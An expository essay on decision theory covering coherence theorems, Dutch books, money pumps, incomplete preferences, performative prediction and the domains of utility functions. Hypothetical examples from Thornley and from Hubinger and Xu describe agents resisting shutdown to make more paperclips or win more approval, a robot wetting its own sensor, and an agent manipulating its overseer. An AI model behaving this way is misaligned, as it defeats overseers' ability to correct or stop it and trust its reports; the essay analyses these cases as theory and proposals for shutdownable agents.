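The rule depends on the gambler being able to reinvest winnings in larger bets. If every stake were fixed at $1, a gambler with enough money to survive a losing streak would gain an average of 20 cents per bet by accepting them all, and wealth would grow by addition. Competition would then favour gamblers who accept every bet with a positive expected gain in dollars, as an agent whose utility is proportional to money does.

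## What do those arguments assume about the bets and the bettor?

In those arguments, bookmakers always pay what they owe, and their customers can only buy, sell or refuse bets. The theorems depend on these conditions and several others, which traders in a financial market come close to meeting but most animals, companies and robots don't. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in a Dutch book or a money pump (a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for nothing) as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. The bookie's knowledge has to be limited in this way because losing money to someone who already knows how a bet will turn out isn't a sign of incoherence.

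### Payment, in money that the agent wants only for what it buys

An agent's price for a ticket reveals its belief only if it expects the bookmaker to pay. The $10 rain ticket was worth $3 to an agent that gave rain a probability of 0.3. If the agent thinks rain would also flood the bookmaker's shop and bankrupt the business half the time, the ticket is worth only $1.50 to it. An observer who inferred the agent's probability of rain from that price alone would get 0.15 instead of 0.3.

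Some bets can never pay out. A ticket on "every raven is black" loses if someone finds a white raven, but no number of black ravens is enough to win it. So an agent should pay nothing for the ticket, even if it is almost certain that every raven is black.

The agent must also want the stakes only for what they can buy. Someone who pays a penny to swap pizzas until they have the one they started with has wasted the penny if they care only about pizza and money, but not if they enjoy swapping. Ramsey said that odds measure belief inexactly partly because people can be unusually eager or reluctant to bet.

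Money can also be worth more to the agent in some states than in others. Suppose the agent will need a taxi if it rains, so a dollar is worth twice as much to it in the rain as on a dry day. It still gives rain a probability of 0.3. It pays the price x of a rain ticket whatever the weather, at an expected cost of (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1)x, or 1.3x. The ticket pays $10 only if it rains, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 2 × 10, or 6. The ticket is therefore worth 6 / 1.3, about $4.62, and by the same reasoning a ticket on dry weather is worth about $5.38. The two prices add up to $10, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book from them. But anyone who inferred the agent's probability of rain from these prices would get 0.46 instead of 0.3.

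Savage's theory can handle this case if we describe the consequences more fully, so that "$10 and stranded in the rain" and "$10 on a dry day" count as different consequences. But his agent must then also rank an act that leaves it stranded in the rain in a state where no rain falls.

### A ticket on wet ground

Suppose the $10 ticket pays if the ground is wet tomorrow evening, and the agent owns a hose. Hosing the ground costs $1 in water. An agent with the ticket can wait to see whether it rains and use the hose if it doesn't. If the agent's probability of rain is 0.3, it collects $10 for certain and pays for water with probability 0.7, so the ticket is worth $9.30. If that probability is p, the ticket is worth 9 + p dollars, which is at least $9 whatever p is.

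The barometer reading moved the agent's price for a rain ticket to either $0.97 or $6.32. It moves the price of this ticket to either $9.10 or $9.63. An observer who knew about the hose could subtract $9 and recover p, the probability of rain. But if the agent has to decide whether to hose before it sees the weather, the observer can no longer do this. Hosing makes the ticket worth $9 and relying on rain makes it worth $10p, so the price is $9 for every p below 0.9.

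Without the ticket, the agent has no reason to use the hose and gives wet ground a probability of 0.3, but once it holds the ticket it is certain that the ground will be wet. An observer who didn't know about the hose would read the $9.30 price as a probability of 0.93, which the agent never assigns.

The prices of different tickets also stop adding up:

| What the agent holds | Value to the agent |
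|---|---|
| Ticket on wet ground | $9.30 |
| Ticket on dry ground | $7.00 |
| Both tickets | $10.00 |

A Dutch book argument adds up the prices an agent sets for each ticket separately, which works only if holding one ticket doesn't change the value of another. Here the separate prices add up to $16.30, so a bookmaker who sold the agent both tickets would pay out $10 and keep the rest. But the agent would refuse to buy both at those prices, because once it holds the wet-ground ticket, the other adds only 70 cents. An agent with both tickets collects $10 without having to pay for water.

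The agent maximises expected utility throughout this example. To describe it correctly, we have to replace "buy" and "refuse" with a longer list of options that includes "buy, then hose if it stays dry". Writing that list requires knowing everything relevant that the agent can do.

A dominance argument, which compares two strategies case by case, is also safe only if the choice between them doesn't affect which case occurs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) retells an example from the decision theorist James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you return to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the $10. Not paying therefore seems to dominate paying, but you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely.

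Ramsey also warned that proposing a bet may change the bettor's opinions, much as a charge brought in to measure an electric field can disturb the field. If a stranger offers the agent a rain ticket for $2 when it would have paid $3, the agent may reasonably wonder what the stranger knows. Even a bookmaker with no inside information causes this problem, unless the agent knows that the bookmaker has none.

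### Bets on one's own acts

The price of a ticket is an even worse guide to belief when the ticket concerns what the agent itself will do. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to hose its patio, and hosing is worth $2 more to it than not hosing. A ticket that pays $1 if the agent hoses is worth $1, because the agent can win by doing what it already prefers, while a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't hose is worth nothing, because winning would mean giving up $2 of value. If the second ticket paid $10 instead, the agent would change its mind and not hose, so the ticket would be worth $8, the $10 payout minus the $2 given up. None of these prices depends on how likely the agent thought hosing was before the offers arrived.

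Isaac Levi argued that an agent cannot coherently assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between, a view known as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Part of his argument relied on the odds at which such an agent would bet. Joyce replied that these bets give the agent new reasons to act, so the agent may still have a belief that the bets fail to measure. Alan Hájek defended a similar conclusion in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016). A diner who always ends up ordering the chocolate cake can surely expect to order it again, even while still deciding.

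Joyce and Hájek have the stronger argument, since the agent with the hose also had a definite belief that its price did not reveal. But their reply makes the coherence theorems less useful here, because it means that any probabilities an agent has for its own acts cannot come from its betting prices.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

A ticket's price doesn't affect the rain, but a bank's prediction that a borrower will default can raise the borrower's interest rate and so make a default more likely. Researchers in machine learning call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines it as prediction that can change reality, and concentrates on cases where the change affects the very thing predicted. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the probability of an outcome with two possible values as

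p*(x, ŷ),

where x describes the case and ŷ is the prediction. For an ordinary bet, ŷ would make no difference.

A forecaster can sometimes make an accurate prediction even when the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability F that the neighbourhood's lawns will be wet, and people water their lawns less when F is higher, so that the true probability is 0.9 − 0.6F. A forecast of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.36, and a forecast of 0.36 makes it 0.684. The forecast matches the true probability only at 0.5625. A prediction like this is performatively stable, which means it is calibrated against the outcomes that result when people act on it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2020.

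There may be more than one such prediction. Suppose depositors withdraw their money whenever a forecaster gives their bank more than an even chance of failing, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. Then a forecast of either 0 or 1 could prove correct, and the forecaster cannot use evidence about the bank's finances to choose between them.

There may also be no probability that is correct once announced. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a forecaster announces a probability of many infections. If it is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing and there are few infections, so the correct probability was 0. If it is one half or less, they do nothing and there are many infections, so the correct probability was 1.

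The paper's solution is to forecast infections separately for each policy. The forecaster gives a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it, and both numbers are correct whatever the policymakers decide. But they will choose distancing, so the forecast for no distancing will never be tested. A bookmaker who sold a conditional ticket on that forecast would have to refund its price. Conditional forecasts remove the influence of the announcement, but at least one of the two always goes unsettled.

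Even in financial markets, where the conditions for betting hold best, traders can change the prices they are trying to predict. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* recounts Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's finding that a famous model of option prices became more accurate because traders used it.

### Why a market of maximisers need not act like one

The coherence theorems also assume that an agent's preferences don't depend on anything hidden inside it that changes as it acts. A market's preferences can depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, which is hidden and changes as they trade. Suppose a market consists of two traders, Ann and Ben, with $50 each. Ann spends all her money on coffee and Ben spends all his on tea, both at $1 a pound, so together they buy 50 pounds of each. Now suppose they bet $40 with each other on a football match before shopping. If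 Ann wins, they buy 90 pounds of coffee and 10 of tea. If Ben wins, the amounts are reversed.

The pair has the same total wealth and faces the same prices in both cases, yet it chooses differently, and not because it is indifferent between the two purchases. After Ann wins, the pair would refuse to exchange its goods for 11 pounds of coffee and 91 of tea, because Ann would object. After Ben wins, it would refuse 91 pounds of coffee and 11 of tea. No single utility function that treats more coffee and tea as better can fit both refusals, so economists say that the market has no representative agent. But an outsider cannot drain the pair's wealth through a series of trades, because both traders must agree to each one and neither will accept a loss.

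Some markets update their prices as a single Bayesian would. Suppose two traders have $50 each and both follow Kelly's rule, maximising their expected log wealth. One thinks the chance of rain each day is 0.8 and the other thinks it is 0.2. The market price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 50 cents. If it rains, the first trader ends the day with $80 and the second with $20, so the next day's price is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 cents. A single Bayesian who began by giving each trader's view a probability of one half would also move from 0.50 to 0.68, because the posterior probabilities of the two views would be 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the traders' shares of the wealth.

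In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth proposed a model that also covers markets like Ann and Ben's. The model is a committee of utility maximisers who must all agree to any change. Suppose one member only wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other only wants mushrooms. Cheese pizza then has utilities (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and a pizza with both (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap only if neither number falls. It will move from cheese to any other pizza, and from any other pizza to the one with both toppings. It will never exchange pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, and it wastes nothing by refusing.

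The model extends to any finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Wentworth places the options in a space with enough dimensions that the system prefers B to A exactly when B is higher than A along every dimension. Each dimension is one committee member's utility function. The smallest number of dimensions that works, called the order dimension, is the size of the smallest possible committee. If a system's preferences depend on how it got to its present state, Wentworth first splits that state in two. For example, a traveller may prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The traveller then has two different states that both look like "in New York" from outside.

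This covers preferences without uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured, but did not prove, that an efficient system facing uncertainty is equivalent to a committee of Bayesian expected utility maximisers. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) uses a related theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which represents a broad class of agents by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a desirability function. However, Bradley derives this from axioms about preferences, while Wentworth wants to derive the committee from the system's efficiency.

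These arguments depend on what counts as waste. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a character called N concedes that a system can be impossible to pump for money and still lack a utility function. N adds the condition that the system never passes up free money. The pizza committee can't be pumped for money, but whether it passes up free money depends on what offers it expects.

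### Options that the agent cannot compare

The committee lacks a preference between pepperoni and mushroom, and so violates completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. The mathematician and economist Robert Aumann, quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought it described real life inaccurately and was hard to accept even as an ideal.

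An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, a customer has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. The customer prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but still has no preference between mint with chips and pistachio. If the customer had been indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, any improvement to the mint would have made them prefer it to pistachio. Thornley calls a lack of preference that remains after such an improvement a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

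An observer who always forces a choice will miss these gaps. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values generally has this fault. The people supplying the data have to pick one of two options and cannot answer that the two are incomparable.

In 2023 Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that any agent not representable as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms about preferences, including completeness, and neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are about sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominated rules, but it assumes a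 numerical loss for every action in every state, so all outcomes are already comparable.

Critics objected that this definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem shows only that an agent that avoids a particular kind of mistake has a particular kind of consistency, and many such theorems exist. The objection is fair as a point about terminology, but it doesn't supply a theorem showing that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise expected utility. People who expected advanced AI systems to become expected utility maximisers had relied on such a theorem.

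One can still argue for completeness without a theorem. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets out to show that rationality requires all the axioms of expected utility theory, and claims to have a compelling money pump for completeness. In a simple money pump of this kind, the ice cream customer starts with mint with chips. Someone offers pistachio in exchange, and the customer, having no preference, may accept. The same person then offers plain mint for the pistachio, and the customer may accept again. The customer now has plain mint but could have kept the mint with chips.

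The customer *may* accept each exchange but doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that in such cases an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the customer won't accept plain mint after giving up mint with chips, and keeps the pistachio. If the customer knows in advance what the offers will be, can predict its own later choices and has transitive preferences, the rule never requires it to act against a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this reply and adds that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness.

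Gustafsson and others think it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on the past, as it seems to under this rule. Thornley answers that this hardly matters to the designer of an artificial agent, who needs to know only whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that the agent plainly can.

Another objection is that an agent following the rule ends up behaving as if its preferences were complete. A customer who has turned down mint with chips reliably picks pistachio over plain mint, just like a customer who prefers pistachio. Thornley accepts that the agent's behaviour becomes complete once it has turned down enough options, but thinks this may take a very long time or never happen. Petersen proves limits on this process in settings without chance events, for agents that may meet options they had not foreseen. Such an agent completes none of its preferences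 if no new options appear, and if some do, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far it can complete them.

Petersen's own rule applies to whole plans. The agent sets aside plans unacceptable by its present preferences, then picks any remaining plan that no other remaining plan previously dominated. An agent that follows the rule with suitable foresight never ends up with a plan worse than another available one. This holds under uncertainty, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

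Wentworth had meanwhile changed his mind about the pizza committee. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, because the members of a committee can do better by signing a contract. They imagine David and John sharing a pizza, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
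| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

A contract can help both of them. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they contract to give them up, they still end up with anchovy half the time, but the other half they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. This raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

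If they start with mushroom only a quarter of the time, giving up both vetoes would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one third. The chance of anchovy stays at three quarters, and the remaining one-quarter chance shifts from mushroom to pepperoni. This raises David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell claim that some contract of this kind exists whenever a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. Preferences without such gaps fit a utility function, so on their account only a utility maximiser has no reason to sign another contract.

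They call the argument intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and list its weak points. The two members have to agree about which offers are likely. They also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. An agent that thinks ahead throughout might not need the contract. In the even case, for example, the plan of accepting both swaps has higher utility for both David and John than the plan of refusing both. Petersen's rule therefore excludes refusing both, and the agent gets the same gains as with the contract while its preferences stay incomplete.

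A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this "just frontloads" the completion of the agent's preferences, which now happens when it picks a plan. Petersen likens the agent to a mule that cannot compare hay with water and sets off towards one of them. We can predict where the mule will end up once it starts walking, but both directions were open to it at the start. The two sides largely agree on what such an agent would do, but disagree on whether "complete preferences" should describe its conduct once it has a plan or the range of plans it would accept beforehand. The difference may matter little for predicting an agent that is already carrying out a plan, but it matters a great deal to a designer who wants more than one plan to be open to the agent at the start.

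Another argument for completeness involves no trades, though it concerns how good outcomes are for people, not what an agent will choose. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. They consider two lotteries, each using a coin toss to decide the lives of two people. In the first, one person gets the artist's life and the other gets the banker's, and the coin decides which. In the second, both get the improved artist's life on heads and the banker's life on tails.

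The second lottery seems better, because each person has the same chance of being a banker and otherwise has a better life as an artist than in the first. But each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first lottery, so it is hard to see how it could be better. If the two lives were comparable, this conflict would not arise. Tarsney and colleagues recognise that a defender of incomparability can avoid the conflict by allowing one lottery to be better than another even when none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the other.

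### Contacts that no bet covers

The betting arguments treat the agent as logically omniscient, so its prices are ready as soon as the bookmaker asks. A physical agent needs time and energy to work out a price. If a robot must price a ticket on whether its battery will last until evening, a long calculation drains the battery and lowers the probability it is trying to estimate. The ticket may also go off sale before the robot has finished.

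Other agents can read or copy a trading program. A seller who has inspected its code can charge $2.99 for every ticket that the program values at $3, and collect almost all the gain from each trade without exploiting any incoherence. If a thousand copies of the program run in the same market, a signal that leads one to buy leads them all to buy, and the price rises before most of them can trade. A copy may be right that a ticket is worth $3 and is on sale for $2, and still get few tickets at that price.

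*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) observes that expected utility theory usually treats an agent's decisions as uncaused, although the environment can influence the agent. For example, a software update could change a robot's utility function between the day it buys a ticket and the day it collects the winnings. When buying the ticket, the robot would have to use its current utility function to value money that it will later spend on different aims.

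Shutdown can be part of an outcome if someone includes it in the description. Thornley imagines an agent that wants only paperclips. If it allows its users to shut it down, it will make one paperclip with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.2. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip at the start but is likely to run for longer, and will make none with probability 0.1 and two with probability 0.9, for an average of 1.8. An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists. Thornley proposes deliberately giving agents incomplete preferences, by training them to have no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. Under some further conditions, such an agent would not give up even one paperclip to change its chance of being shut down.

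Bets cannot measure an agent's beliefs about its own destruction if money is useless to it afterwards. A ticket that pays $10 if the agent is destroyed is worth nothing to it, because it will never spend the winnings. A ticket that pays $10 if the agent survives is worth the full $10 to it, because the money it spends on the ticket and the money it wins both matter only if it survives. These two prices add up to $10, so they are coherent, but they are the same whether the agent thinks its chance of survival is 99 per cent or 1 per cent.

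## What does the utility function take as its input?

The set of possible inputs to a utility function is its domain, and two expected utility maximisers can have utility functions with different domains. An agent that cares only about money it can spend would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out after its own destruction. An agent that cares about how many paperclips exist would buy such a ticket if the prize were ten paperclips and the price were low enough, because the paperclips would exist even after the agent was destroyed.

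A utility function returns a real number, so its type is X → ℝ, but saying that an agent has one doesn't specify X. In the coherence theorems, X is a set of bet outcomes, while AI researchers often use rewards, states of the world or whole trajectories. The table shows six candidates for X for a robot that tends a lawn using a moisture sensor in the grass.

| Input | Utility is high when | What the robot does |
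|---|---|---|
| Bet outcome | a rain ticket pays out | buys the ticket if it is cheap enough |
| Observation | the sensor reads "wet" | wets the sensor |
| State of the environment | the lawn is wet | waters the lawn |
| Whole history | the lawn gets water every Monday and at no other time | waters on Monday and ignores brown grass on Thursday |
| Action | the robot opens the valve | opens the valve, even if the tank is empty |
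| Internal state | the robot's memory says that the lawn is wet | edits its memory |

The utility function's input can affect which action is best even when the agent's beliefs stay the same. Suppose the lawn is dry, and the robot can either turn on the sprinkler or pour a cup of water over the sensor. The sprinkler works with probability 0.9, and when it works it wets both the lawn and the sensor. The cup always wets the sensor but leaves the lawn dry. If utility depends on the lawn, with 1 for wet and 0 for dry, the sprinkler has expected utility 0.9 and the cup 0. If utility depends on the sensor reading, with 1 for "wet" and 0 for "dry", the sprinkler still has 0.9 but the cup has 1, so the robot pours the water over the sensor.

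### Cartesian world models

Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu set out the possible domains systematically in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*. They assume a Cartesian boundary, a sharp line between an agent and its environment, though they acknowledge that physical reality contains no such line. Environmental states E lie on one side and the agent's internal states I on the other. Observations O cross the line towards the agent, and actions A cross it towards the environment. Four maps connect these types of object:

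decide: I → A

execute: E × A → E

observe: E × A → O

orient: O × I → I

When a map involves chance, it returns a probability for each possible result. In the lawn robot, *decide* takes the memory and returns an action, such as turning on the sprinkler. Given a dry lawn and that action, *execute* returns a 90% probability of a wet lawn. *Observe* turns the state of the lawn into a sensor reading, and *orient* combines that reading with the old memory to produce a new memory. Together, these maps form a partially observable Markov decision process without rewards and with internal states added.

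A utility function can take any combination of the four types as input, along with the time step. There are 15 combinations, not counting the empty one. A question-answering machine, for example, values different answers to different questions, so its utility function needs both an internal state (which holds the question) and an action (the answer). The agent maximises the expected sum of utility over all time steps.

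Hubinger and Xu's paperclip maximiser sees the world through a 1080 × 1920 monitor and acts on it through a keyboard and mouse. Its utility function takes the environmental state as input and returns the number of paperclips in it. The agent has a reason to send any email or place any factory order that would lead to more paperclips, but it doesn't value anything on the screen for its own sake.

Twitch-bot has no sensors and no memory, so it has only one possible observation and one possible internal state. It can twitch or not twitch. Twitching at the first step has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, so the best decide map always returns "twitch". Even with the paperclip maximiser's screen, keyboard and knowledge, twitch-bot would have no reason to order anything from a factory, because its utility function doesn't take future states of the environment as input.

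Twitch-bot's indifference to the future also depends on its utility function counting only the current time step. If every future twitch had utility 1, a robot that understood its situation would have a reason to protect itself and collect spare parts, since a broken robot can't twitch. Hubinger and Xu make the same point about an agent that adds up human approval of its actions over time, which would resist shutdown to get more approval later. A utility function over actions therefore doesn't guarantee modest behaviour.

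A utility function over observations rewards tampering with the sensors because many states of the environment produce the same reading. If a robot's utility depends only on the reading of a moisture sensor in a lawn, a wet lawn and a dry lawn with a wet sensor are worth the same to it, so it brings about whichever is easier. A robot that doesn't know it can wet the sensor directly will water the lawn, and will start tampering only once it learns that it can.

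The robot that values a wet lawn also depends on its sensor, but only as evidence of whether the lawn is wet. Its world-model predicts that pouring the cup would leave the lawn dry, so pouring it has no value. This robot has a reason to protect the sensor, since a false reading could lead it to leave a dry lawn unwatered.

One advantage of defining utility over observations is that the function never needs translating when the agent's model of the world changes, because the set of possible observations stays the same. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers this solution but points out that the builders of an artificial agent care about its effects on the environment, for which any reward signal is only a proxy.

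Hubinger and Xu also consider utility functions over the maps themselves. An agent that picks actions to win a human overseer's approval might persuade the overseer that it is conscious and deserves a reward. Another agent might adopt the decide map that the overseer would most approve of. The second agent has no direct incentive to tamper, because an overseer would disapprove of an openly manipulative map, but it could still adopt a map that looks safe but isn't.

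### Does every behaviour maximise some utility function?

An agent that cares about promises needs a utility function that covers past events as well as the present state, because a snapshot of a watered lawn doesn't show whether the person who watered it was keeping a promise. A utility function over whole histories can include both. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that if the input is a whole history, any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function.

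Take any policy π and, for every history h and action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π collects 1 at every step, and no policy can do better at any step. Grace (2021) illustrates this with a creature that just twitches around on the ground, whose utility function could give 1 to whatever it does. The construction needs a small change if the agent can affect how long it runs. If a robot following π would switch itself off at dusk, it could instead stay on, forgo 1 at that step, and then collect 1 at every step through the night. To prevent this, we give every step after a departure from π a utility of 0.

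Shah infers that an agent can maximise expected utility without pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls this argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and goal-directed behaviour.

The construction also makes the person with the circular pizza swaps a utility maximiser, since a utility function over histories can give its highest value to exactly that series of swaps. But if we first fix the domain as the final slice and the number of pennies left, with more pennies better, the swaps can't maximise utility, because refusing them all would have left the person with the same slice and an extra penny. The claim that someone maximises utility then has content, because some behaviour would refute it.

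Hubinger and Xu give an even simpler case. The environment is a single switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone. If the two positions have different utilities that stay constant over time, an agent whose utility depends only on the switch's position would move it to the better position and stop. So if an agent flips the switch at every step, its utility can't depend only on the switch's position.

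The reason for fixing the utility function's domain has to come from outside the coherence theorems. If developers train an AI system by grading its results, such as games won or programs that run, we have reason to expect it to produce those results efficiently. Competition for a resource can give us a similar reason. In a classroom stock market, most pupils might want only to make the share prices show funny numbers. They would buy high and sell low, and do well by their own standards. But a pupil who wanted play money would take it from them, and their trades would soon be too small to move the prices.

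Shah accepts that coherence arguments can support conclusions about goals when combined with an assumption of this kind, such as the existence of a money-like resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. The theorems alone don't show that an advanced AI system will pursue goals. A good argument for that conclusion has to include facts about how people build the system or what it competes for.

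### Utility attached to events

Adding detail to outcomes creates its own difficulty. *Risk*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's decision theory textbook, discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child. If "Abbie gets the treat" has utility a and "Ben gets the treat" has utility b, the coin toss has expected utility (a + b)/2, which cannot be greater than both a and b.

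The mother values fairness, so her preference isn't irrational. We can represent it by including in each outcome whether chance decided it. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's method then requires her to consider a lottery with the prize "Abbie gets the treat, and chance did not decide it", which no lottery could award. Savage's theory has the same problem, because it requires her to rank impossible acts.

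Alternatively, each outcome can be a complete world, containing everything that would be true if the agent chose the act. Schwarz describes this idea as natural and popular in ethics. But an agent smaller than its world can't store even one such outcome.

The theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, and for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem, needs neither impossible lotteries nor complete worlds. Its agent has preferences among events, or propositions, which are anything that might be true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "Ben gets the treat". Where von Neumann and Morgenstern would use a lottery between A and B, Jeffrey and Bolker use the event "A or B". If A and B exclude each other, the utility of this event, which Jeffrey calls its desirability, is

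Des(A or B) = [P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, suppose a gardener gives drizzle a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 4, and a storm a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of −5. If these are the only ways it can rain, the desirability of rain is

(0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × (−5)) / 0.3 = 1.

The desirability of rain lies between those of a storm and of drizzle, as required by averaging, the theory's main condition on preferences. If a forecast swaps the probabilities of storm and drizzle, the desirability of rain drops to −2, even though the gardener likes each of them as much as before. In Savage's theory, consequences have utilities and acts have expected utilities. Jeffrey does not distinguish utility from expected utility, because every desirability is already an average over the ways an event could come about.

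Acts are events too. Suppose the grass survives with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.2 if the gardener waters the lawn, and that these results have desirabilities of 5 and −5. "I water the lawn" then has a desirability of 3. The probabilities are conditional on the act, so the gardener needn't first find a set of states that watering doesn't influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes the awkward consequence that the agent seems to assess its own options from a third-person perspective.

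The gardener can split drizzle into drizzle with wind and drizzle without, then split each of those by the result of a coin toss, and so on. A complete world would be an event too specific to split further. Bolker's theorem assumes there are no such events.

The theorem also needs a condition called impartiality, which tests whether two events are equally probable. Jeffrey defended it by saying "The axiom is there because we need it". Even with this condition, preferences don't determine a single probability function. Suppose an agent gives a fine day probability 0.4 and desirability 3, and a wet day probability 0.6 and desirability −2. We can multiply the probability of every event by 1 + Des/4, where Des is the event's original desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. The fine day now has probability 0.7 and desirability about 1.7, and the wet day has probability 0.3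 and desirability −4. As long as every original desirability is safely above −4, the new numbers satisfy the averaging formula and give the same ranking of events.

So nobody could tell from the agent's preferences alone whether it considers wet days likely and fairly bad or unlikely and very bad. Economists who attribute to people only the beliefs that their choices reveal count this against the theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this result is right, because only excessively strong conditions on preferences could determine a person's beliefs completely.

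### Why events might suit an agent inside the world

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Abram Demski, 2020) argues for a view of this kind and against what Demski calls reductive utility, which combines three claims: beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, utility is a function of those configurations, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy. Under reductive utility, if the agent values beauty and the universe consists of quarks, the utility function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience.

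*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes that a theory of agents that are part of the physical world should cover every proposition the agent can consider, including "I will do X", and leave out everything the agent thinks impossible. Savage's theory meets neither condition, while Jeffrey and Bolker's can meet both. The essay doesn't claim that this solves every problem of embedded agency, and one of its authors thinks the theory still needs a way to represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control over something.

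Demski's objection to computable utility functions uses the example of a button. Pressing it on any day gives a utility of 10, and never pressing it gives −10. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it finds a 1. If the string contains only zeros, the program will search forever, so no computer can calculate this utility function for every world.

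An agent that evaluates events doesn't have to search the whole string. Suppose it gives probability 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, and 1/2 to never pressing it. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/3 and its expected utility is about −3.3. After two days, the figures are 1/5 and −6. Each update takes a line of arithmetic. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

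In comments on the essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of agents, replies that the example works only because its probabilities are convenient. If someone instead picked a computer program at random and pressed the button when it halted, the agent could easily compute what happens on any given day. But no computer can calculate the probability that a random program ever halts, so the agent couldn't calculate its expected utility. Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions.

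In response to the problem with quarks, Kosoy proposes keeping the utility function but defining it over large-scale things such as people. Physics then gives a more detailed account of how those things behave. Demski answers that there might be no single large-scale description that captures how people value things, because they move between descriptions and can always add a new fact to any world they imagine. Kosoy's reply about the random program weakens the argument from computability, but Demski's argument from the agent's limited size doesn't depend on the button. Both reject utility over particles, but they disagree about whether one fixed set of high-level states could replace it. Kosoy also fairly objects that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't specify the language of the agent's propositions or how desirabilities should change with observations.

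### Goals about things nobody observes

People care about many things they can't observe, such as whether a friend is happy or whether strangers in another country are safe. In a world-model, a variable that the agent infers but never observes is a latent, or hidden, variable. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own world-models.

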